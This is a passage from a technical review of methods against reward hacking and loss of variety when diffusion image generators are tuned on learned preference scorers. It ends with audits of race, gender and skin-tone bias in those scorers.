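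Researchers could settle the matter by training the same generator at several penalty strengths, and without a penalty, until all the runs reached the same training score. They would then plot held-out scores, variety and people's ratings against the training score instead of the number of steps. If the curves coincided, the penalty would only be slowing training, but if the curves for the penalised runs stayed higher, it would be preventing some of the damage. Each setting would need several runs, because chance events early in training can determine which style a generator adopts.

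### Stopping early

If a penalty mostly delays hacking, stopping training sooner may do nearly as well. The developer saves the model at intervals, checks each saved version with held-out scorers or by eye, and keeps the last one from before image quality declines. One run produces many candidates, while each strength of a KL penalty has to be tried in a separate run. Black and colleagues picked their models this way, and Apple's developers also stopped early.

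The right moment to stop training depends on what the developer checks. In the table above, the penalised model at step 400 beat the base model on HPSv3 and PickScore, but GenEval was still at 0.72 and more than a third of the variety had already gone. A developer who watched only preference scores would have stopped too late to preserve variety.

Some exploits also appear too soon for early stopping to avoid them. Liang and colleagues saw hacking very early in training on rule-based rewards such as GenEval. Training on several rewards together delayed it, but shortcuts could still come to dominate in long runs, so Liang and colleagues recommend keeping early stopping as a safeguard.

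### Shrinking the learned change

Developers can also weaken the tuning after training has finished. Because LoRA keeps the learned change in separate weights, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, they can add only part of it to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fully tuned one. A single training run covers the whole range, so trying another value only requires generating new images.

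Clark and colleagues proposed this scaling as a practical trick, and Jena and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for it. Suppose the training loss is shaped like a bowl around the tuned weights. Add a penalty of strength $a$ on the squared distance from the base weights, giving more weight to directions in which the bowl is steeper. The lowest point then moves to

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\frac{1}{1+a}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

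so halving the learned change is equivalent to training with $a=1$. The argument requires the tuned weights to lie at the bottom of such a bowl, and the bowl to extend most of the way back to the base weights. A run that stopped before it converged meets neither condition reliably. The result explains why scaling is a reasonable thing to try, but can't predict how much variety a particular $\alpha$ will restore.

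Neither LoRA scaling nor the KL penalty was consistently better. LoRA scaling tended to give a better combination of score and variety for models tuned on PickScore, while the KL penalty seemed to do better for those tuned on HPSv2. LoRA scaling looked competitive on FID but did poorly on recall and on the spectral distance, especially with Stable Diffusion XL.

### Base model first, tuned model last

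LoRA scaling weakens the tuning equally at every denoising step, and a standard KL penalty uses one strength throughout. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because the early steps settle the broad content of an image, while the late steps only add detail. They illustrate this with one-dimensional data in two clusters, around 1 and −1. Adding noise gradually merges the clusters. Denoising a very noisy point can lead to either cluster, but denoising a slightly noisy point almost always leads to the nearer one. Variety in layout therefore depends mainly on the early steps, and restraining the late ones blocks stylistic changes that people may want.

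Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), needs no additional training. At each step the program runs both models and mixes their predictions:

$$\hat f(x_t,t)=\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad \gamma(t)=1-\Big(\frac{T-t}{T}\Big)^p$$

Here $t=T$ is the noisiest time and $t=0$ is the finished image. With $p=2$, the setting used for the example pictures, the base model has all the weight at the start, 75% halfway through, 44% three-quarters of the way through and none at the end. A higher $p$ keeps the base model's weight high for longer. A user can change $p$ for each image, but running two networks at every step roughly doubles the computation.

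To measure the trade-off, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the base model's images from the same seeds. They varied the strength of each remedy and plotted FID, recall and spectral distance against the score on two larger sets of prompts. AIG gave the best trade-off on both generators. Its advantage was clear for models tuned on PickScore and smaller for those tuned on HPSv2.

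Two features of the comparison favour AIG. First, the plots score models with the same scorer used in training, so a model that hacked it would look better than it was. Second, all the tuned models, including those with a KL penalty, received gradients only through the last of their 25 sampling steps, so the penalty never directly corrected the early steps that AIG protects. A penalty applied throughout sampling, as in Flow-GRPO, might have preserved more variety.

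Jena and colleagues also ran a user study with 36 participants, who cast more than 1,500 votes. In each comparison, participants saw nine AIG images and nine from the unrestrained DRaFT model for the same prompt, and judged them on diversity, quality and fit to the prompt. They favoured AIG on diversity and quality, with no loss of fit. Giving every participant equal weight didn't change the pattern much, so a few frequent voters weren't responsible for it. The study shows that people prefer AIG to a collapsed model, but participants didn't compare AIG with LoRA scaling or a KL penalty.

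AIG works only if good pictures are close to those the base model would draw. Jena and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for style but doubtful for counting or spatial relations, and they found that AIG did little to improve how well pictures fit the prompt. Given the prompt "a dog right of a tie", for example, the base model would probably put the tie on the dog before the tuned model took over. AIG would then risk losing what the model had learned about spatial relations from Flow-GRPO training.

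### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, changes which images the KL penalty applies to. A penalty on an image that deserves its high score only slows learning. GARDO therefore looks for images that do much better on the training score than on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For image $x_i$ it computes

$$U(x_i)=w(x_i)-\tfrac12\big[w_1(x_i)+w_2(x_i)\big]$$

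where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on the training score, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are its shares on the other two. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text rendering, but only 30% on looks and 20% on ImageReward, has $U=0.65$. Initially, only the tenth of images with the highest $U$ receive a penalty.

During training, that share grows when the average $U$ in a batch exceeds its recent maximum and shrinks when the average falls below its recent minimum. But if no images tie, an image beats the same fraction of the batch on average under every scorer, so the average $U$ is zero however much the scorers disagree. The adjustment therefore responds to ties in the training score, not to suspicious images.

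GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model at least every 100 steps, and sooner if the divergence between them passes a threshold. The penalty then limits how fast the generator moves, but not how far it can end up from the base model. Suppose the penalty applied to every image and training reached the optimum before each replacement. Each phase would multiply an image's probability by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so twenty phases at $\beta=0.04$ would have the same optimum as a single phase at $\beta=0.002$. Real phases are too short to reach the optimum, but replacing the reference model still weakens the pull toward the base model.

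Variety needs separate protection, which GARDO provides by changing the advantages in GRPO. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's DINOv3 distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If an image with an advantage of 1.3 has a near copy 0.05 away, its advantage drops to 0.065. An image with an advantage of 0.4 and a nearest neighbour 0.20 away ends up with 0.08, so it now has more influence than the first. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

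He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with different combinations of these parts:

| Training on GenEval | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| The same, with $\beta=0.01$ for all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
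| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned GenEval as well as unpenalised GRPO, avoided most of the loss on HPSv3 and finished with more variety than the base model. The ordinary penalty still gave better PickScore and HPSv3 results, but a much lower GenEval score. Omitting the division by the standard deviation helped only slightly. When He and colleagues trained on text rendering instead, GARDO scored 0.92 on that task after 600 steps, with HPSv3 at 9.75 and diversity at 21.60. After 1,400 steps, its text-rendering score had risen to 0.96, while HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51 and diversity to 21.03.

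The gain in variety didn't carry over to DiffusionNFT. There, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity fell to 14.57, a third below the base model and only slightly better than the 13.70 with the ordinary penalty.

A strong penalty for moving away from the base model can make it harder to learn skills that the base model lacks. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested them on prompts for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO with $\beta=0.04$ 9%, unpenalised GRPO 28% and GARDO 38%.

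It is less clear that GARDO works because it selects suspicious images. Penalising a tenth of the images at $\beta=0.04$ averages 0.004 per image, less than half the strength of the ordinary penalty in the table, and replacing the reference weakens it further. The published tables don't include a run that penalises a random tenth, which would show how much the selection contributes. He and colleagues also count the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their held-out measures, although GARDO uses both to select images, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. If both scorers used for selection share the training scorer's mistake, GARDO won't flag images that exploit it.

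### Anchoring to real images

The reference doesn't have to be a model at all. DDRL, a reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models, anchors the generator to real data with a forward KL term, which averages over the data instead of over the generator's own images:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

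Training can't change the first logarithm. Lowering the rest means making real images more probable under the generator, which is roughly what the ordinary denoising loss does. A developer can therefore continue ordinary training on captioned images alongside the reward, as ReFL did in 2023, without running the base model at every step.

Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, training on images from the dataset could help a generator recover variety it has lost. For example, if the model has stopped drawing lighthouses in daylight, the dataset still contains photographs of them, and training on each one makes the model more likely to produce such images.

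The optimum has the same form as for the reversed penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed, with real data in place of the base model. The choice of dataset therefore matters, because a dataset full of dull photographs pulls the generator towards them. A hand-picked dataset avoids this, but the optimum preserves that dataset's proportions among images with equal scores.

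## Can better scorers or rewards for variety fix these failures?

Keeping a generator close to its base model limits the damage from a flawed reward but leaves the reward unchanged. Some developers instead try to make the reward harder to exploit, and others add a bonus for images that differ from one another.

### Training on several scorers

A picture that exploits one scorer may get an ordinary score from another, so adding the two scores together dilutes the exploit. How much this helps depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $M$ scorers has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise of any two has correlation $\rho$. Their average then has noise with variance

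$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

Averaging four scorers cuts the noise variance to a quarter if their noise is uncorrelated, but only to 62.5% if the correlation between scorers is $\rho=0.5$. At that correlation, no number of scorers brings the variance below half. HPSv2 and PickScore may well share many errors because they start from the same CLIP network.

Liang and colleagues' generator left out backgrounds when they trained it on GenEval alone. When they added HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, it still drew the requested objects and its scenes became richer again, though long runs could still end in shortcuts. Their method uses a critic, a copy of the generator that predicts the final score from a half-finished image. A critic with a single output for all the rewards learned slowly because the scorers use different scales, so they gave it a separate output for each. They then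 trained on CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Critic method, a separate model for each reward | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.98 |
| Critic method, all three rewards together | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.92 |
| GRPO, a separate model for each reward | 0.301 | 0.360 | 0.96 |
| GRPO, all three rewards together | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.77 |

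(The base model's GenEval score is far below the usual 0.63, probably because Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt.)

With the critic, joint training kept 93% of the gain on GenEval but only 73% of the gain on HPSv2.1, while GRPO kept 75% on GenEval and 89% on HPSv2.1. Equal weights evidently don't give the rewards equal influence. Because these are all training rewards, they show how much the rewards reduce the gains on one another, and the evidence for less hacking comes from the pictures.

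Hong and colleagues also used a more independent measure, GPT-4o's rating of realism. Training on HPSv2 alone had lowered this rating for the larger Janus-Pro model, but adding the Grounding DINO detector to the reward raised it to 0.570, above the base model's. The bent rackets and merged bodies remained, since a sum of two scores can't penalise flaws that neither detects.

### A scorer for malformed objects

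To fill that gap, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward. They trained no new network. They ask an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compute

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

from the probabilities of the two answers. About 200 labelled images serve to improve the wording of the question. The program collects images that the current wording gets wrong, generates reasons for the errors and new wordings, and keeps the wordings that fit the labels best. One resulting question directs the model to lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells it to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

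In a test with 202 pairs of clean and faulty images, ArtifactReward rated the clean image higher in 161 pairs, tied on 2 and got 39 wrong. Its accuracy was 0.80, and the next best scorer, ImageReward, reached 0.68. ArtifactReward's accuracy would be too high if any of the images used to tune the question also appear in the test.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training rewards and to T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines four rewards, including HPSv2. GPT-4o rated the results:

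| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
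| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten cases. Aesthetic ratings fell wherever HPSv2 was part of the reward, and slightly for the larger model trained on ORM. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of exaggerated colour, which is plausible, since the ratings that fell all stayed above the base model's. HPSv2 training had lowered the larger model's rating for consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416, and ArtifactReward raised it only to 0.426.

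ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer with errors of its own. Wang and colleagues point out that a generator can keep changing in ways that exploit a static scorer's weaknesses. For example, it might learn to avoid hands and crowds instead of drawing them correctly. Because the method needs few labels, a developer could label new images during training and rewrite the question, which takes much less work than retraining a preference scorer.

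### Flattening the scorer

ArtifactReward targets faults that people have labelled. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to block exploits that nobody has identified. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which changes to an image too small for a person to notice make a classifier give a different answer. If a tiny change to a picture raises its score a lot, the increase probably doesn't reflect anyone's taste. So they rate each image by the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

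$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)\;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the neighbourhood, and the last step is a first-order approximation, which subtracts more from an image where the score changes steeply. For example, with $\rho=0.01$, two images that score 0.30 and 0.29, with gradients of length 2 and 0.5, have flattened scores of 0.280 and 0.285, so the second image now ranks higher. This doesn't require retraining the scorer.

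A second version changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels. The program moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, computes the training gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Kim and Sim report that each version reduces hacking and that the two work better together. In one comparison, training with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2.1 raised the HPSv2.1 score but made other scores and the pictures worse. Training with the flattened scorer improved all the scores.

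They also measured steepness directly while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. Steepness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. But these measurements were taken over the course of training, and two quantities that both drift steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The improvement in held-out scores is better evidence that flattening helps.

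Flattening should work best against narrow errors. HPSv2's bias towards saturated colour is probably a broad one, because a slightly altered oversaturated picture is still oversaturated and still scores well. The method also needs a scorer with gradients, which rules out GenEval. Like dropout, it can't protect variety, because the altered scorer still gives some image the highest score.

### Larger scorers

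Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers for text withstand optimisation better. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for images. Their scorer, a vision-language model from ByteDance, is given two images for a prompt and judges whether one is better than the other. The reward is the probability of "yes". To make the comparison demanding, they generate several images with the untuned model and use the winners of the scorer's comparisons as references.

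Researchers trained scorers with 1 to 26 billion parameters, then used ReFL to tune two generators against each one. People checked whether the images contained the key elements of 240 prompts, with a maximum score of 100.

| Scorer size | Accuracy on unfamiliar preference data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
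| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

People, rather than another scorer, confirmed the gains. But the gains are in how well pictures fit the prompt, and a picture can contain every requested element and still have a bent racket. Accuracy on familiar data predicted the outcome less well. The 4-billion-parameter scorer got 65.4% on that data and the 2-billion-parameter scorer got 69.4%, yet Seedream improved more when trained with the larger scorer.

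Wu, Gao and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking and greatly relieved mode collapse. They base this on the variance of the reward, which stayed high late in training with the largest scorer and shrank early with the small ones. But reward variance is a poor measure of either problem. A generator that had collapsed to a single picture per prompt would still produce varied scores if one prompt's picture always scored 0.5 and another's always scored 0.9. Conversely, a hundred different pictures could all score 0.95. Measuring distances between images of the same prompt would test the claim about mode collapse directly.

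### Comparing images instead of scoring them

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) addresses the flaw in GRPO that turns tiny score differences into large advantages. It replaces each image's score with its win rate in pairwise comparisons within the group. The paper argues that a judge can pick the better of two similar images more reliably than it can give each a well-calibrated score.

Replacing scores with win rates doesn't by itself remove the amplification. If a judge ranks four images without ties or contradictions, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same as for the four nearly equal scores discussed earlier. Any benefit must therefore come from a more trustworthy ranking. Win rates can even increase the amplification when one image in a group is terrible and the other three are almost equal, because they spread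 those three images' advantages widely, while scores would keep them similar.

In *RewardDance*, switching the 8-billion-parameter scorer from rating single images to comparing pairs raised the human rating from 71.6 to 73.0 on FLUX.1-dev and from 81.0 to 81.6 on Seedream. These gains are small, and judging every pair in a group of 24 images takes 276 comparisons instead of 24 scores. Comparisons also don't reward variety. If all the images in a group are identical, they tie, and the generator gets no signal to make a different one.

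### Rewarding rare kinds of image

A reward for variety has to depend on the other images in the group. Liu, Huang and colleagues base DiverseGRPO on a simple model of how kinds of image compete. Let $w_k$ be the share of the generator's output that belongs to kind $k$, and $\bar r_k$ the average score of that kind. Under ordinary training,

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big)$$

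A kind that scores above the current average grows until it has displaced the others. To counter this, DiverseGRPO measures DreamSim distances between the $N$ images in a group and sorts the images into clusters. An image in a cluster of size $n_k$ gets the total reward

$$R_i=Q_i+\beta\sqrt{N/n_k}$$

where $Q_i$ is its quality score and $\beta=0.7$ (a different $\beta$ from the KL penalty's). In the lighthouse example, sunsets scored 1.0 and daylight scenes 0.8. If the clusters match those two kinds, their total rewards are equal when sunsets make up about 60% of the images, so the mixture settles there instead of at 100%. If both kinds score the same, it settles at 50:50 whatever the base model's proportions. A KL penalty can't make rare good images more common in this way.

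DiverseGRPO also restrains the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in these steps because it divides by the noise variance, which is largest early on. DiverseGRPO drops that division and penalises only the first four steps.

In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at training step 720. The bonus kept such views in the output, and their quality improved later. Across three set-ups the method gave these results against Flow-GRPO:

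| Generator and training scorer | DreamSim distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 → 0.152 | 1.365 → 1.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 → 0.158 | 1.350 → 1.396 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 → 0.185 | 1.304 → 1.324 |

DiverseGRPO raised diversity by 14 to 19% and also raised PickScore slightly in each case. However, the baseline had no KL penalty, because Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning too much for a direct comparison. The results therefore can't show whether DiverseGRPO beats a well-tuned penalty.

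Other developers reward narrower kinds of variety. The survey by Liu, He and Li describes DisCo, which compares the faces within a single picture and penalises those that look too similar.

### DRIFT

Liu, Li and colleagues make three changes to GRPO in DRIFT. The first is to generate twice as many images as needed and train on the half that lie closest together in DreamSim's feature space. They argue that outliers with extreme scores would otherwise sharpen the distribution too much. Training on similar images may also protect variety because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. If the group contains only sunsets, training favours the better sunsets without taking probability from daylight scenes.

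The improvement comes from selecting which images to train on, not from generating more of them. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 16 candidates per prompt gave a DreamSim distance of 0.47 and a rescaled PickScore of 0.54. Training on only eight selected candidates gave 0.58 and 0.73. Generating 16 images and selecting eight made training 28% slower than generating just eight.

The second change adds random noise to the encoded prompt during training, most strongly at the early denoising steps. This raised diversity by 3 to 15%, depending on the measure, while keeping the score similar. Adding the noise only when generating the final images had no noticeable effect.

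The third change is a diversity reward, the average squared DreamSim distance $d(x_0)$ between an image and the rest of its group. Liu, Li and colleagues construct it from the change in diversity at each denoising step. The intermediate terms cancel when added up, which leaves

$$R_{\text{int}}=\gamma^T d(x_0)-d(x_T)=\gamma^T d(x_0)$$

if the starting noise $x_T$ counts as having zero diversity. ($\gamma$ is a discount factor and $T$ the number of steps.) They cite a theorem that rewards built this way leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem applies to a process with a fixed end only if the final term is the same for every outcome, and here it is larger for unusual images. With a weight of 0.5 and $\gamma=1$, an image that scores 0.85 with a distance of 0.3 beats one that scores 0.90 with a distance of 0.1. The reward does change what training favours, as it must if it is to prevent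 the collapse that the original objective produces.

Liu, Li and colleagues compared DRIFT with other methods after training on PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | SD 1.5: DreamSim | SD 1.5: CLIP | SD 1.5: score | SD 3.5 M: DreamSim | SD 3.5 M: CLIP | SD 3.5 M: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.268 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.213 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.111 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.097 | 0.74 |
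| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.110 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.46 | 0.126 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.118 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.114 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.143 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.124 | 0.91 |

DRIFT had the highest score and the most variety of the tuned models, but still much less variety than the base models. The KL penalty in this comparison had a strength of only 0.001, so a stronger one might have preserved more variety. The models were also trained on the same scorer, PickScore, so DRIFT's higher score could mean better pictures or more thorough exploitation of the scorer.

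A scorer's faults will probably persist even if the model is also rewarded for variety. Liu, Li and colleagues note that PickScore's training data contain many prompts for sexual or otherwise unsafe images, and that tuning on PickScore may make such images more likely even for innocent prompts. A reward for variety doesn't correct that tendency and could simply produce a wider range of unsafe images.

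### Can a generator exploit a diversity reward?

A diversity reward is another learned measure, and a generator can raise it without giving users a more useful choice. Noisy or broken images can inflate the measured distances between images, so Liu, Li and colleagues capped the reward. If the cap is too low, most images reach it early in training and the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

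DiverseGRPO has a similar weakness. In a group of 24, an image alone in its cluster gets a bonus of 3.4, while one that shares a cluster with eleven others gets 1.0. With a scorer that runs from 0 to 1, that gap is larger than any possible difference in quality scores, so a botched image alone in its cluster could earn the highest reward in the group. Quality scores stayed steady, so this probably didn't happen often enough to do visible harm. GARDO avoids the problem by applying its diversity factor only to images that score above the group's average.

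DRIFT trains on DreamSim, so some of its gain in variety may be specific to that network. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it recovered 52% of the DreamSim distance that GRPO had lost, but only 20% of the CLIP distance. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the figures were 34% and 23%. In separate tests of DRIFT's parts, the diversity reward raised DreamSim distance by 50% and CLIP distance by 29%, whereas noisy prompts and sample selection each raised CLIP distance more than DreamSim distance. But the diversity reward also raised recall by 49%, far more than the other two parts did, so much of the added variety is probably real.

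Even a distance measure not used in training would give botched images higher variety scores because they are unusual. Researchers could exclude these images by measuring variety only among images that people judge to be good, much as Zhang and Liu did with correct GenEval images.

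## Do scorers rate pictures of people differently by race, gender or looks?

Besides the errors with objects, colours and distorted bodies described so far, a scorer can make systematic errors about the people in a picture. Auditors can look for these errors without tuning a generator, by scoring existing images and checking whether the scores vary with the race, gender or looks of the people shown. However, it is hard to find images that differ only in these traits.

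### Race and gender in matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored three counterfactual image sets with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, VQAScore and CLIP. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a wider range of professions and surroundings. Some prompts described a person with an adjective, as in "a photo of a friendly person". Most of the adjectives came from psychological research on how people judge social groups and ranged from "honest" and "competent" to "dishonest" and "powerless". Other prompts included an occupation or a loaded word such as "thug" or "exotic".

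For each scorer and image set, they rescaled the scores so that 1 means one standard deviation. They then fitted a linear regression for each prompt:

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\epsilon$$

Suppose White men have an average score of 0.2 for some prompt, White women 0.1, Black men −0.1 and Black women −0.4. With White men as the baseline, the coefficient for Black subjects is −0.3 and the coefficient for women is −0.1. Those two effects alone would give Black women an average of −0.2. Their actual average is 0.2 lower, so the interaction term $\beta_3$ is −0.2. If the images are well matched and the scorer measures only quality and fit, all three coefficients should be close to zero.

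Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the images within each matched set by score and averaged the ranks for each racial group. Ranking removes the effect of anything the whole set shares, such as the background. It doesn't measure the size of a gap, because a group that always scores highest ranks first whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1. But even a tiny gap matters if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several equally good images.

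HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for negative prompts such as "dishonest". This suggests that the two scorers give White faces an advantage whatever the prompt, since merely linking White faces with good character should have reversed the order for negative adjectives. PickScore and CLIP showed smaller gaps, and CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last.

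VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive prompts and below them for negative ones, in all three image sets. VQAScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, so it tended to score Black subjects as better matches than White subjects for "dishonest" or "threatening". This is a stereotype about character rather than an error about image quality. An audit that averaged over positive and negative prompts could miss it, because the two gaps would partly cancel.

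Occupations produced the largest gender gaps, especially on the CausalFace portraits. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps for a scorer named an occupation. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women hold. The exceptions all favoured men, whose faces scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female occupations. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and workplaces also indicate the job.

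Among the SocialCounterfactuals images, some of the largest gender gaps came from prompts such as "meek", "poor", "seductive" and "terrorist". Racial gaps were also large for political and religious descriptions, including "liberal" and "conservative". Testing many prompts at the 5% level will produce some significant coefficients by chance, so patterns that recur across scorers and image sets are better evidence than the result for any single word.

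### A conflicting result for HPSv2

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, audited image scorers as part of a study of video generators, and their results for HPSv2 differ sharply. They used FLUX to generate 100 images for each of many prompts that named a person's ethnicity, gender and activity, such as baking or fishing. They then scored each image against a prompt that left out the gender to measure gender bias, and against one that left out the ethnicity to measure ethnic bias.

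| Scorer | Men's average minus women's, in standard deviations | Highest-scoring ethnic group | Lowest-scoring ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | White | Indian |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | Middle Eastern | White |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | Latino | Black |
| PickScore | −0.12 | East Asian | Indian |

HPSv2.0 scored images of men far higher than images of women, while the later HPSv2.1 scored images of women slightly higher, so an audit of one release may not hold for the next. The gaps between ethnic groups were smaller. Cai and colleagues convert each group's score into a share, and equal scores would give each of the seven groups 14.3%. White subjects got the lowest share from HPSv2.0, about 10%, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPSv2 ranked them highest.

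The two audits used different images and prompts, and possibly different releases of HPSv2. The FLUX images also weren't matched one by one. If FLUX gave Middle Eastern bakers more colourful kitchens than White ones, HPSv2's bias towards vivid colour could raise the scores of those images even if it didn't respond to the people in them. Three annotators checked 100 of the images, and for 97 of them a majority agreed that the picture showed the requested person. They didn't test whether the pictures of different groups were equally good.

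### How well can images be matched?

Matched sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their images sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. A true counterfactual for race isn't well defined, because no single facial feature constitutes race. A generator trained on fewer Asian faces may also draw them less well, so a lower score could partly reflect worse image quality. Few users ask an image generator for "a photo of a benevolent person", and preference scorers may be erratic on such unusual prompts.

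*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) compared versions of the same image that differed only in skin lightness, to avoid comparing different faces. The audit covered 210 real photographs from FairFace, a dataset with labels for seven racial groups, and 54 portraits generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Xu darkened and lightened the skin in each picture in small steps, up to 15 points either way on a lightness scale from 0 to 100. For scorers that need a prompt, Xu used only "a photo".

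The asymmetry compares the effects of lightening and darkening. The drift is the change in skin tone from keeping the highest-scoring of four candidates instead of a random one. Xu measures it with ITA, a dermatological scale in degrees on which lighter skin has higher values. Negative numbers in the table mean that darker versions did better, and asterisks mark results that stay significant after a correction for multiple tests.

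| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Drift, synthetic faces | Drift, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On synthetic faces, the aesthetic predictor appears to favour darker skin strongly, with a drift of 26°, or about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. On real faces the drift disappears, and the small remaining asymmetry favours lighter skin. Most of the other synthetic results also shrink, vanish or reverse on real faces, so auditors can't rely on a synthetic test for the direction or size of a bias.

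The aesthetic predictor and PickScore scored real photographs highest when the skin was close to its original lightness, and lower when it was made darker or lighter. Xu interprets this as a preference for unaltered pixels. To test this, the audit applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty for the aesthetic predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Both scorers therefore seem to penalise the alteration itself rather than a particular skin colour.

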